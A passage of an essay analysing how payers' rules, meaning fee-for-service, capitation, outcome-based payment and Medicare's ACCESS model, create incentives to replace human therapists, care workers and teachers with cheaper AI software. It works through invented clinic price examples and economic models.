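# Payer incentives and the replacement of human care by automated care

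## Who pays for care, and what a relational service is

Many people do not pay the full price of their psychotherapy, home care in old age or schooling. An insurer, public programme, local authority or school funder pays some or all of it, and health economists call such a body the payer. Software can now do part of this work, such as holding a conversation modelled on therapy, reminding an old man to take his tablets or tutoring a child in algebra, and it usually costs far less per hour than a person. Payers' spending rules therefore do much to determine where software replaces people.

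An insurer might have to choose between two treatments for a forty-year-old woman with moderate depression (the prices here are invented). Twelve weekly sessions with a therapist would cost $1,440, at $120 each. Twelve weeks with a chatbot that leads her through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour, would cost $150. If the insurer expects both to lower her score equally on the PHQ-9, a short patient questionnaire on the severity of depression, the chatbot is a much better purchase. The woman may agree, since she can use it at three in the morning without fear of being judged. Or she may want somebody who knows her and would notice if she stopped turning up, and the PHQ-9 does not measure whether she has that.

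Legislators and economists have begun to propose different rules for this choice. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), due to take effect on 1 January 2027, forbids the state's health insurers and payers in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover psychotherapy that an AI system conducts directly with a patient. Its preamble allows AI as an assistive tool that must not replace "the therapeutic relationship". In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), a volume of answers by invited experts, the health economist Richard Frank suggests a separate payment for chatbot sessions proven safe and effective. Payment would begin only after the patient has had contact with a human clinician, and the price would be a fraction of the clinician's.

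### What the relationship adds

Therapy, elder care and teaching are relational services, meaning their value depends partly on a continuing relationship between provider and recipient. Some of their value also comes from tasks such as teaching a patient techniques, washing and dressing someone, or explaining fractions. A relational outcome is a result of the relationship that matters to the recipient, such as trust, companionship, dignity or being known. In therapy, it may be enough trust for the patient to say aloud what they have told nobody else. Researchers use questionnaires to score something close to this, the therapeutic alliance. For a widower who lives alone, the care worker's morning visit may be the only conversation of the day, and a worker who has come for two years can tell when he is quieter than usual. A teacher who knows a pupil can tell whether she is bored or confused.

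The sociologist Allison Pugh spent five years interviewing and observing therapists, teachers, chaplains and others. She uses the term "connective labour" for the work of seeing another person and having that person feel seen. In UVA Today's *Q&A* about her book *The Last Human Job*, she points out that nobody necessarily pays for this work as such. People pay for a result, such as a pupil's grasp of algebra or a diabetic patient's ability to manage the condition, and the teacher or nurse uses connective labour to achieve it.

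Pugh also holds that the relationship has value in itself, as Thomé (2025) explains in *The Irreducible Link*, a review of the book. It gives both sides dignity and self-understanding, which a test score doesn't measure. If the relationship mattered only as a means to learning algebra, payers could judge it by the algebra results, and a program that produced the same results without it would leave the pupil no worse off. Much of the disagreement over automated care depends on how much value the relationship has in itself, which surely differs between a person learning to manage a fear of flying and a person who has nobody to talk to.

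Human contact does not guarantee any of these outcomes. Pugh found that practitioners have less time to attend to people in clinics and classrooms that are short of money, and also at more commercial providers. Thomé adds that the book portrays connection extremely positively, although politicians and salespeople use it too. A fair comparison is between the chatbot and the therapist the woman would actually get, who may be hurried and may leave after a month.

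### Why the payer and the recipient may choose differently

People in England can refer themselves for NHS talking therapy free of charge (*Talking therapies*, NHS, 2025), so the health service has a financial reason to prefer the cheaper treatment and the patient does not. This preference need not be selfish. The $1,290 that the insurer saves by giving the woman a chatbot would pay for eight more chatbot courses, or most of a course of human therapy for somebody else, and a public payer with a waiting list has some obligation to the people on it.

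The payer also knows less about the service than the recipient does. It sees bills, visit counts, prescriptions and perhaps a questionnaire score. Frank describes the quality measures in American mental health care as often crude, applied unevenly if at all, and seldom tied to consequences for a practice. An insurer with so little information could replace a good therapist with a mediocre program and see only the saving, or keep paying for years for a therapist who helps nobody.

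Members of American health plans change insurer often, so one insurer's decisions about care affect what the next one pays. Under Medicare Advantage, private plans cover older and disabled people in return for fixed payments from the federal government. Meyers, Ryan and Trivedi (2023), in *Trends in Cumulative Disenrollment in the Medicare Advantage Program, 2011-2020*, found that 48% of members had left their contract after five years, and 53% of those who also had Medicaid. Turnover is faster among people who buy their own cover. Wolf, Slosar and Menashe (2022), in *Assessment of Churn in Coverage Among California's Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollees*, found a median stay of 14 months, and most people who left moved to an employer's plan or to Medicaid. If an insurer in that market pays for therapy now, hoping to prevent a relapse in three years, any savings will mostly go to another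 payer.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the people who left a Medicare Advantage contract moved to another contract with the same company. When Meyers and colleagues counted only departures from the parent company, the five-year figure fell to 26%. Some people also return to an insurer they left. *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018* (Fang, Frean and colleagues, 2022) followed three million members of Anthem, a large commercial insurer where one of the authors worked. About one in five left each year, but about a third of those who left returned within five years. Fang, Frean and colleagues conclude that insurers can gain from investing in members' long-term health. Even with returners included, only 35% of members were with Anthem five years after they first appeared in the data.

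Separate budgets have the same effect even when no one changes insurer. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers spent too little on workers' health because they knew workers would leave, which led to higher medical costs in retirement. In England, a council that replaces a home visit with a sensor keeps the savings, while the NHS pays for the hospital stay if the person then falls and is admitted.

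Insurers with short horizons favour whatever saves money this year, which will often be the software. But human care can also save money that quickly. If a therapist keeps a patient out of hospital next month, the insurer recovers the cost of the therapy long before the patient leaves.

### Why human services grow dearer

The price gap between the therapist and the chatbot is likely to widen even if the chatbot never improves, because of an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into two sectors. In one, which includes most manufacturing, output per hour of work grows at a steady rate *r*. In the other it does not grow, because the customer is buying the labour itself. A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour, and nobody wants it played with fewer players. Teaching is Baumol's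 clearest case, since parents and colleges judge its quality partly by how small the classes are.

Wages in the two sectors have to rise more or less together, or the second would lose its workers. Let *W* be the wage at the start, and let *a* and *b* be the starting output per hour in the stagnant and the growing sector. After *t* years the cost of one unit of output is:

- in the stagnant sector, *W*e^(*rt*) / *a*
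- in the growing sector, *W* / *b*

The second formula doesn't depend on time, because higher output per hour exactly offsets higher pay. The first has no such offset, so cost rises without limit. If pay grows 2% a year, the therapist's $120 session costs about $240 after thirty-five years, even though the therapist is no worse at the job.

Society may still be able to afford therapists. In the model, a session always costs the same number of hours' pay, so a payer whose budget grows as fast as wages can keep buying as many sessions as before. But software belongs to the sector where productivity grows, so each year the payer could buy more of it for the price of an hour of human care. Baumol expected some services like therapy to disappear or become luxuries and others to come to depend on public money, and he warned that their quality was at risk.

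The evidence supports a milder form of the mechanism. In *Productivity growth in Europe*, Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor examined sixteen sectors in sixteen European countries from 1995 and found that prices rise faster where productivity grows more slowly. Across the full sample, when output per hour grew one percentage point less, prices grew about 0.18 of a point more, whereas Baumol's model implies a full point. They found no drag on Europe's overall productivity growth so far.

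Some economists see automation as good news for human work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas argues that cheap automated goods make people richer, and that richer people spend more on the "relational sector", which includes teachers, nurses and therapists, because the human being is part of what they are buying. This is plausible for people who spend their own money. But the woman with depression cannot use the money she saves on groceries to get more hours with a therapist under an insurance plan whose terms somebody else has set. She can only pay privately, if she has the means. According to Thomé, Pugh fears that poorer people will get the machines first while the wealthy keep human professionals.

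### Three ways of paying

A payer that has decided to fund a service must still choose how to pay the clinic, care agency or school that provides it.

Fee-for-service is payment for each visit or procedure. The woman's clinic would earn $1,440 for twelve sessions, but nothing for pointing her to a chatbot unless the payer had created a fee for that.

Under capitation, a clinic receives a fixed payment per person per period, whatever services the person uses. The clinic keeps what it does not spend, so it gains when it meets the same need at lower cost. Payers can also be paid this way. Medicare Advantage plans, for example, receive a fixed sum from the government and then pay clinicians by whatever method they choose.

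Outcome-based payment depends wholly or partly on reaching a measured result, such as halving the patient's PHQ-9 score. If payment depends only on the result, the provider is free to use a therapist, a program or both. The effects of this kind of payment depend heavily on which result is chosen.

### Replacing, adding and reaching

The same chatbot can substitute for human care, replacing contact with a person that would otherwise have taken place; add to it, for instance by giving the patient exercises between sessions; or reach somebody who had no care at all. Thomé reports that Pugh heard three matching arguments for automation: that it is "better than humans", that the two are "better together", and that it is "better than nothing". *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) draws a related distinction between companionship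 software used where no human was available and the presence of a professional who has chosen to attend and answers for the result.

Adding AI to human care is the easiest arrangement to find at present. Aetna, an American insurer, plans an on-demand service for 2027 in which members reach licensed clinicians by chat, phone or video and AI tools handle notes and administration, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Aetna to launch 'on demand' virtual mental health services in 2027*. Many patients also add AI to their care themselves. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners, who had seen a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support. Seven in ten were concerned about it. One thought people turned to the technology because it felt "safer". Recipients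 sometimes want automated care, so a payer's ban on it can also go against their wishes.

Substitution is harder to see. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026), a psychologist at the American Psychological Association said she had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume found few direct job losses and largely theoretical savings. But job counts can miss substitution, because patients can lose human contact without any worker losing a job. A strike at Kaiser Permanente, which is both an insurer and a provider of care, was partly about what one of those involved called "the erosion of licensed triage". Triage is the first assessment that decides what care a patient gets. Kaiser replied that its AI does not replace clinical expertise. It was evaluating tools from Limbic, a British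 company, to help members get access to care, but had not put them to use.

Which of the three uses a payer is funding depends on what would have happened otherwise, which the payer partly controls. An insurer that pays therapists too little to keep them in its network leaves some patients without care, and a chatbot offered to those patients then counts as reaching the unserved. That description is accurate over a single year, but over ten years the chatbot may be a substitute for human care.

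### What payers buy, count and measure

Whether payers' rules favour replacing human care when this leaves recipients worse off depends on three linked factors: what the payer pays for, what it counts as a benefit, and what it measures. Each factor can favour either human or automated care.

If the insurer pays only for visits to a licensed clinician, the woman's therapist is safe from replacement however good the chatbot becomes, but a fixed payment per member gives the clinic a reason to switch her to the chatbot. How the payer defines benefit also matters. Many public payers count health, often in quality-adjusted life years (each is a year of life in full health, or its equivalent), so companionship counts only as far as it makes her healthier. This puts the therapist at a disadvantage if both treatments relieve depression equally well. The disadvantage is much smaller if the relationship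 is what makes the treatment work, because its benefit is then counted as health.

How a payer measures care determines how much of the counted benefit it can observe. A questionnaire at twelve weeks favours care that relieves symptoms quickly, and a follow-up at two years might reverse the ranking. Requiring clinical trials excludes a new chatbot that has none, but gives a chatbot with good trials an advantage over a local clinic that has never recorded outcome scores. Fixing one step does not fix the next, so an insurer could ask every patient about loneliness and change nothing if no payment or coverage decision depended on the answers.

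## How payment methods change the reward for replacing human time

The same app can earn a clinic money under one contract and lose it money under another. Suppose a clinic treats depression with ten sessions of therapy (all prices in this example are invented). Each session costs $80 to deliver, mostly in therapist's pay, and the insurer pays $110 for it. The clinic could instead give each patient an app that costs the clinic $40. The insurer has no billing code for the app, so the clinic can't bill for it.

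Under fee-for-service, the clinic makes $30 on each session, or $300 on a patient who has ten. If it provides only the app, it bills nothing and loses $40. Now suppose the insurer switches to capitation, and the fixed payment includes $900 for each patient with depression. The clinic then keeps $100 if it provides ten sessions and $860 if it provides only the app.

A clinic can also combine the two. The app plus three sessions costs $280, which earns $50 under fee-for-service and $620 under capitation.

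An outcome-based payment can sit on top of either method. Say the insurer adds $500 to the $900 whenever a patient's PHQ-9 score halves. Half of patients get there with ten sessions, half with the app plus three sessions, and 40% with the app alone. The clinic's average margin per patient is then:

| Payment method | Ten sessions | App plus three sessions | App alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | $300 | $50 | –$40 |
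| Capitation | $100 | $620 | $860 |
| Capitation plus $500 for a result | $350 | $870 | $1,060 |

The bonus hardly changes the clinic's choice. Therapists bring in $50 more in bonuses per patient than the app does, but ten sessions cost $760 more. The bonus would have to exceed $7,600 for ten sessions to pay better than the app, and $2,400 for three sessions plus the app to do so. Outcome-based payment protects human care only where people do far better than software on the chosen measure, or where the bonus is large.

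If a clinic paid by capitation must also pay for hospital care, its saving from the app depends on how many patients are admitted. With a hospital stay at $15,000, the clinic loses its whole $760 saving if patients on the app are about five percentage points more likely to be admitted. The more costs a fixed payment covers, the more reason a clinic has to care whether the cheaper option works.

The protection under fee-for-service is also fragile, because it depends on automated sessions having no billing code. If the insurer paid $110 for each of ten automated sessions, the app would earn the clinic $1,060, more than under plain capitation, and the clinic would gain by scheduling more of them. Richard Frank's proposal to pay a fraction of the clinician's price for automated sessions avoids this. At $10 a session, the app would earn the clinic $60, much less than the $300 it earns from the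 therapist.

### Paying for what the payer can measure

Economists worked out much of the theory behind these figures decades before anyone could automate a therapy session. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure some of them better than others. The worker chooses a list of efforts *t* at a personal cost *C*(*t*). The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, *x* = *μ*(*t*) + *ε*, and pays a fixed sum *β* plus a rate *α* for each unit of signal. The value of the job to the worker is

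*α*ᵀ*μ*(*t*) + *β* − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* *α*ᵀΣ*α*

The first two terms are expected pay. The last term is what the worker would give up to avoid uncertain pay, where *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals.

When workers care only about their total effort, not how it is divided among tasks, a higher reward for one task draws effort away from the others. If the employer cannot measure one of those others at all, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonuses, even when some tasks are easy to measure. This requires workers who would do a decent job without a bonus, which is plausible for most teachers and therapists. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the test.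 Some teachers cheated, including a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes test answers in 1989 to improve her performance rating.

Similarly, a clinic that earns a bonus for lower PHQ-9 scores can expect to do best by moving money and hours towards whatever lowers the score and away from anything patients value that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

The argument for a fixed wage does not support capitation, because a capitated clinic keeps all of the money saved by ending a session early, while a salaried therapist keeps none of it. In the terms of the model, capitation is a very strong reward for spending less, which is an easily measured task.

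To avoid this problem, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, and attach strong incentives only to the measurable job. A school might pay for arithmetic software based on results and pay its teachers fixed salaries for everything else. This works when the tasks can be cleanly separated, but I doubt they always can be in therapy, since a patient may complete her exercises mainly because somebody she trusts will ask about them next week.

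### Savings that the contract does not forbid

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. Their manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The benefit to society, *B*, and the manager's cost of running the service, *C*, are

- *B* = *B*₀ − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)
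- *C* = *C*₀ − *c*(*e*)

Here *c*(*e*) is the saving from cutting costs, *b*(*e*) is the quality lost as a result, and *β*(*i*) is the gain from better ideas (a different *β* from the fixed sum above). Cutting costs does not breach the contract even though it lowers quality, because no contract could list in advance everything that good care involves.

A private contractor can cut costs without approval and keeps the savings. It therefore puts effort *e* into cutting costs until the last dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar, *c*′(*e*) = 1. The best level of effort for society is lower, where *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1, because society also bears the loss of quality, *b*(*e*). A government employee needs approval for any change and receives only part of the gain, so has less incentive to cut costs or improve quality. Contractors are therefore generally cheaper, but their quality may be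 higher or lower.

In the clinic example, replacing ten sessions with the app saves $760. Suppose the app relieves depression equally well and the patient loses only the relationship. The swap is a net gain if the relationship is worth $500 to her and a net loss if it is worth $1,000, but a capitated clinic that looks only at its margin makes the swap in both cases.

This is harsher than the situation Hart and colleagues model. They assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, which they acknowledge is a substantive assumption. It could easily be false for a widower whose care worker is his only company.

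ESMOR, a private company, won a contract to hold people awaiting deportation in Elizabeth, New Jersey, partly by assuming lower wages than a rival bidder. The contract specified what types of worker the company should hire, but ESMOR could still hire guards whose previous job had been guarding goods in warehouses. It also broke the contract's training requirements. When a riot began in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. A payer that buys "behavioural health contacts" from a clinic without defining "contact" gives the clinic at least as much discretion over who or what provides them.

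Competition can help if recipients notice poor quality and leave. Hart and colleagues expect this to work well for schools, where parents choose, and much less well in health care, where patients often cannot tell that a hospital has skimped. Relational outcomes differ because a patient is probably the best judge of whether her therapist knows her, even if she is a poor judge of the therapist's technique. If she can change clinics and take the capitation payment with her, the clinic has some reason to keep the therapist. This protection is weak for someone with dementia, or in a town with one clinic.

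### Which technologies companies invent

In *The Health Care Quadrilemma*, Weisbrod (1991) argues that payment methods also affect what companies develop. For decades American insurers paid hospitals whatever a treatment had cost, so inventors could expect to sell anything that improved care, at almost any price. A payment fixed in advance gives them a reason to look for technologies that cut costs, provided quality does not fall "too much". Because a new drug typically takes 12 to 15 years to reach the market, developers have to act on the payment rules they expect in future.

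One of Weisbrod's examples comes close to automation. After the American government capped its payment for kidney dialysis, manufacturers developed larger dialysers that cut a session from six to eight hours down to about four. This saved clinics a good deal of staff time and reduced patients' contact with nurses by hours, though many patients must have preferred the shorter sessions. In another case, 3M ended promising research on an advanced cochlear implant, a device for people with severe hearing loss, because hospitals would have lost money on it under fixed payments.

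Weisbrod presents the essay as a personal interpretation, and some of the evidence in it counts against that interpretation. Health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a flat annual fee per member, spent less per person than other insurers, mostly because they sent fewer people to hospital. But their costs rose at about the same rate, and they do not seem to have adopted new technologies more slowly. If only a minority of buyers use a payment method, it may have little effect on which technologies the industry develops for the whole market.

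### What happened when Medicare changed hospital payment

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, provides the best available test of whether payment rules shift care from people to equipment. Until October 1983, it reimbursed hospitals for its share of their labour and capital costs. It then began to pay a fixed amount per admission, based on the patient's diagnosis, to cover operating costs, but continued to reimburse buildings and equipment at cost. Hospitals now had to pay for an extra nurse themselves, while Medicare still paid its share of an extra scanner.

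Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2008), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, used the fact that the reform mattered more to some hospitals than to others. Medicare patients accounted for 38% of patient days in the average hospital, with wide variation around that figure. The study followed about 6,200 hospitals a year from 1980 to 1986 and estimated

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *β*(POSTₜ × *m*ᵢ) + *ε*ᵢₜ

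where *y* is an outcome such as the ratio of capital to labour, *m* is the hospital's Medicare share before the reform, and POST is 1 in the three years after it and 0 before. The terms *α*ᵢ and *γ*ₜ remove fixed differences between hospitals and changes common to all of them in a given year. The coefficient *β* then captures how far hospitals with many Medicare patients moved away from those with few.

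For the capital-labour ratio, measured as depreciation over operating expenses, *β* was 1.129 percentage points. At the average Medicare share, this implies a rise of about 0.42 points from a base of 4.5, or roughly 10% over three years. The ratio rose because labour inputs fell by about 2.6% a year at a hospital with the average Medicare share, relative to one with no Medicare patients, while capital inputs hardly changed. The average hospital also added about one facility to the 25 it already had. Patients' stays became shorter, which suggests that hospitals used more intensive treatment early on to save days of nursing. Acemoglu and Finkelstein found little sign that the two groups of hospitals were on diverging trends before 1983, and the main results held up under many checks.

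In the clinic example, capitation makes the app more than eight times as profitable as the therapist, but hospitals facing a real change in the price of labour responded by only a few per cent a year.

The comparison with AI is loose in several ways. Capitation normally covers software as well as staff, so a clinic pays for its own app, although at $40 a patient this matters little. The hospital figures leave out most doctors because American hospitals did not employ them. Payroll makes up just under two thirds of "labour inputs", which also include supplies and purchased services. The count of facilities is an even rougher guide to automation, because the list of 113 includes chaplaincy, social work and hospice care alongside CT scanners. Acemoglu and Finkelstein looked separately at ten advanced technologies. After correction for the number of tests, the evidence of faster adoption held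 up for three, none of which replaces a conversation: open-heart surgery, CT scanning and neonatal intensive care.

The study also does not settle whether patients were worse off. Earlier research had found no substantial harm to health from the reform, but it did not examine whether patients missed the extra days of nursing.

Medicare's payment rules for home health care also favoured equipment. Its later system of fixed payments for this care excluded durable equipment, such as hospital beds and oxygen supplies, from the fixed amount.

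### Why clinics may automate too little

Many people in American health care worry about the opposite problem. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) summarises a May 2026 workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American body that assesses digital health products. Health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal officials took part. The main example was high blood pressure treatment, where an AI system might continuously adjust a patient's medication between visits or instead of them.

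PHTI's account of fee-for-service matches the clinic example, including the danger of new billing codes. Spending could rise very fast because an extra automated session costs almost nothing to provide and clinicians' time doesn't limit the number of sessions. AI that assists clinicians can also raise spending. If note-writing software cuts the cost of a session from $80 to $60 and the insurer still pays $110, the clinic's margin rises from $30 to $50 and it has more time to see patients. A clinician still provides the care, but the insurer saves nothing.

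On this argument, even capitation does not give clinics enough reason to automate. An organisation that adopts clinical AI has to retrain staff, redesign its work and decide when the software may act alone. It pays for this upfront, while any savings come later and often go to someone else. Most clinics also deal with many payers under different contracts, and redesigning care for the minority of patients under capitation is impractical.

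If the clinic in the example has to spend $200,000 before the app is ready for use, it needs about 263 capitated patients with depression to recover the money at $760 each. If only one in five of its patients is under capitation, it needs more than 1,300 patients with depression in total. A large health system would easily have that many, but a practice with four therapists would not.

As evidence, PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts as accountable care organisations, which are groups of providers that take responsibility for the total cost of a set of patients' care. Only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid use disorder, a high-priority chronic condition, and they used it to complement traditional care, not replace it. The survey covered one condition and appeared in 2023, so it is weak evidence of what the same organisations would do with current AI systems.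 However, some of the obstacles it points to are organisational, and better software does not remove those. A former executive of an accountable care organisation told the workshop that clinicians resisted changing how they worked even where the incentives were right.

PHTI and the critics of automated care mostly agree about how the incentives work but disagree about the goal. PHTI wants payment to lower the long-term cost of care by "substituting technology for labor-driven activities" while health outcomes stay the same or improve. It regards Medicare's ACCESS model, which pays low rates for measured results, as the most concrete step so far. PHTI doesn't analyze whether patients lose anything besides measured health. That omission matters more for depression or old age than for blood pressure, where a reading captures most of what the patient wants.

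### Cutting the price of human sessions

A payer can change these margins by paying therapists less, without changing the payment method. On 20 May 2026 Aetna gave notice of lower rates to clinicians who bill through Alma, a company that handles insurance paperwork for more than 24,000 mental health practitioners. According to a protest letter from the American Psychiatric Association and APA Services (2026), Aetna proposed to pay the same for a session of 53 minutes or more as for one of 37 to 52 minutes, and to stop paying psychologists more than therapists with a master's degree. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, put the cuts at 30% to 40% in its press release *Big Medicine Cuts Therapist Pay, Worsens Mental Health Access Crisis* (2026).

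Aetna then retreated in part. ClearHealthCosts, a news site that covers medical prices, reported that Alma told its clinicians on 8 July that longer sessions and higher qualifications would still earn more. Alma also said that pay would fall overall from 15 August, a month later than first planned. One Alma therapist reported a cut of 30%. Optum, part of UnitedHealth, had already cut rates in 2024 for clinicians on two such platforms, by amounts that therapists put at between a few dollars and $43 a visit. Medicare, by contrast, has raised its valuation of timed services such as psychotherapy.

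In the clinic example, a 30% cut lowers the fee from $110 to $77, below the session's $80 cost. The clinic then loses $30 on ten sessions or $40 on the app, so fee-for-service no longer protects the therapist. The clinic will probably leave the insurer's network, as Barbara Griswold, a therapist who advises others on insurance, expects many to do. Any chatbot the insurer then offers to patients who cannot pay privately will count as reaching people without care.

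The original proposal would also have rewarded shorter sessions, because a therapist who gets the same fee for 45 minutes as for 60 earns a third more per hour by choosing 45. The American Psychiatric Association and APA Services warned of this pressure to shorten visits.

Eight days after the notice to Alma's clinicians, Aetna announced its on-demand service, whose clinicians are trained to work in single sessions. Aetna said they had answered members within 13 seconds during the initial launch. Zynnyme, a firm that advises therapists, pointed out that an insurer wanting to replace long-term therapy would first cut the pay for it and then announce the substitute. Zynnyme added that it was not alleging a plan, and the timing alone cannot establish one. The service offers brief contact with a clinician instead of a continuing relationship, a substitution an insurer can make without automating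 therapy.

The Kaiser Permanente therapists who went on strike for a day in March 2026 describe a similar change in triage. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker, told NPR that a licensed clinician used to screen each new patient for 10 to 15 minutes. Unlicensed operators now do this from a script, or the patient completes an electronic visit. The triage team at the Walnut Creek site has shrunk from nine people to three. The therapists fear that AI will be used next.

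Their fear is a prediction, but it has some logic. Once an organisation has reduced a conversation to a script, software can follow the script too, and managers will compare the software with an operator reading aloud rather than with an experienced clinician. Kaiser keeps what it saves on triage, but it also pays for the hospital stay if a script misses a suicidal patient, so it has a financial reason to find out whether the cheaper screening is safe.

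## Medicare's ACCESS model: payment for results at $180 a year

In July 2026 Medicare began offering organisations a fixed yearly sum to treat people for depression and anxiety. Medicare withholds half of its share of the payment until it knows whether patients' scores improved, and organisations can use therapists, software or both. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, calls the programme ACCESS, short for Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions. The voluntary test runs until June 2036 and covers people in Original Medicare, where the government pays clinicians directly. Depression and anxiety make up its behavioural health track. The other three original tracks cover chronic muscle and joint pain and two stages of heart, kidney and metabolic disease.

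Like PHTI, CMS warns in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* that adapting fee-for-service to software could raise spending sharply. ACCESS therefore combines capitation with outcome-based payment.

### What $180 buys

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the prices in force until the end of 2027. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes the rest, although an organisation may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone in the track.

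| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | $180 | $90 |
| Medicare's share | $144 | $72 |
| Paid monthly | $72 | $36 |
| Withheld until the year ends | $72 | $36 |
| Patient's share | $36 | $18 |

In the first year Medicare pays $12 a month for six months, then nothing until it has assessed the results.

At $80 an hour, the cost of a session in the earlier clinic example, $180 pays for two and a quarter hours of a therapist's time a year, or about 11 minutes a month. If the organisation waives the patient's share, the payment covers an hour and 48 minutes a year. In either case, spending it all on therapy leaves nothing for software, reporting or the physician whom every participant must appoint as medical director. Medicare's ordinary fee for one 45-minute psychotherapy session is somewhat over $100, depending on the region and the therapist's licence, so the ACCESS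 payment for a year is less than the fee for two sessions.

Medicare also pays the patient's own doctor about $30 for reviewing an update from the organisation, up to about $100 a year. That maximum is more than half of the $180 a year the organisation can earn for providing the treatment.

### What counts as a result

To qualify for the first-year rate, a patient must score at least 10 on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety that runs from 0 to 21. Suppose a patient starts at 16 for depression and 11 for anxiety. The patient counts as a success if the PHQ-9 score falls by at least 5 points and the GAD-7 score by at least 4, and as a failure if either target is missed. If the anxiety score had started at 6, it would only have had to stay below 10.

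CMS describes these targets as the smallest clinically meaningful change, not the goal of treatment. Someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 22 to 17 has met the depression target but is still ill enough to enter the programme as a new patient.

Medicare then looks at the organisation's success rate *S*, the share of its patients who met every target. Leaving aside a second possible deduction, it pays, per patient,

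$144 × *S* / 50%

with a ceiling of $144 and a floor of $72. A success rate of 40% earns $115.20. A rate of 20% would earn $57.60 by the formula, but the floor lifts it to $72. CMS may expel organisations whose results are too poor, and it has said that it will raise the 50% threshold in later years.

For an organisation with 100 patients, each extra success between the 25th and the 50th is worth $288. Extra successes outside that range are worth nothing. If human contact raised the success rate from 40% to 50%, the organisation would earn $2,880 more, or $28.80 per patient. That pays for about 22 minutes of a therapist's time per patient per year.

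If the clinic in that example had the same success rates under ACCESS and waived the patient's share, it would lose $656 per patient on ten sessions and $136 on the app plus three sessions. It would make about $75 on the app alone.

The rules do not require an organisation to provide more human contact than that. It must keep patients engaged, which can mean periodic check-ins, but CMS requires no "specific type or intensity of encounter beyond what is clinically appropriate". Licensed clinicians must provide or supervise the care, and the organisation must refer patients elsewhere if they need more than it offers. CMS excludes some of the people at greatest risk from the track, including those with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders or moderate to severe dementia.

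Two other questionnaires cover more than symptoms, but CMS has set no target for either. One asks the patient a single question about how much he has changed since treatment began, and the organisation only has to submit the answer. The other, the World Health Organization's 12-question disability schedule, covers six areas of life, including dealings with other people. CMS first planned to require organisations to submit it, but made it optional until the end of 2027 while it considers a payment target for daily functioning. Such a target might reward treatment that helps the widower see more of his friends, but it would not measure whether he has a therapist or trusts that therapist.

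The lower price in later years also gives organisations less reason to keep patients long-term. CMS expects established patients to need fewer resources, which may be true once a man's depression has lifted. But if his score is still 11, the organisation must lower it by another 5 points for half the money. It can also decline to offer him a second year, as long as it refers him elsewhere.

### When patients start care elsewhere

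If an organisation enrols the widower, neither it nor its affiliates can bill Medicare's ordinary fees for him during the year. A clinic could not, for example, collect $180 for an app and then charge separately for three sessions with its own therapist. He can still see an unaffiliated therapist, whom Medicare pays as usual.

If too many patients begin certain kinds of care elsewhere, Medicare cuts the organisation's payment through what CMS calls the substitute spend adjustment. Despite the name, the calculation counts patients, not dollars. Let *R* be the share of an organisation's patients who received no listed service from another Medicare provider for the same condition during their year. If *R* is at least 90%, there is no cut. Below that, the cut is

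1 − *R* / 90%

up to a maximum of 25%. At 80%, for instance, the organisation loses 11% of its payment. Medicare compares this cut with the one for poor outcomes and applies only the larger.

The behavioural health list has four kinds of service: a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation, a digital mental health treatment device, the set-up of remote monitoring, and the start of collaborative care, in which a primary care practice treats the patient with advice from a psychiatrist. The original list in the Request for Applications included psychotherapy sessions, but CMS has since replaced it with one that doesn't. The organisation therefore loses nothing if the widower keeps seeing a therapist he already has, but if he looks for a new one, the first appointment may well be a diagnostic evaluation, which is on the list.

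An organisation with 100 patients loses nothing when the first ten start listed care elsewhere. Each additional patient who does so reduces its payment by $160, more than the full $144 Medicare pays per patient, until the cut reaches its maximum. CMS wants to avoid paying twice for the same care and to make organisations treat their patients fully. But the rule also gives organisations a reason to discourage patients from seeing a psychiatrist, which conflicts with their duty to refer patients who need one.

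I expect this to matter less than the ban on ordinary billing. An organisation with a 40% success rate already faces a 20% cut, so referrals increase its loss only if more than 28 in 100 patients start listed care elsewhere. The billing ban applies from the first patient and rules out the usual way of paying for software and human sessions at the same clinic.

### Improvement that would have happened anyway

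Depression often lifts without treatment, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Statisticians call the second problem regression to the mean: a group chosen for high scores will usually score lower next time, even if nothing has changed. If *m* is the average score among the people an organisation screens and *r* is the correlation between two scores taken some months apart, a person who first scores *x* can expect a later score of about

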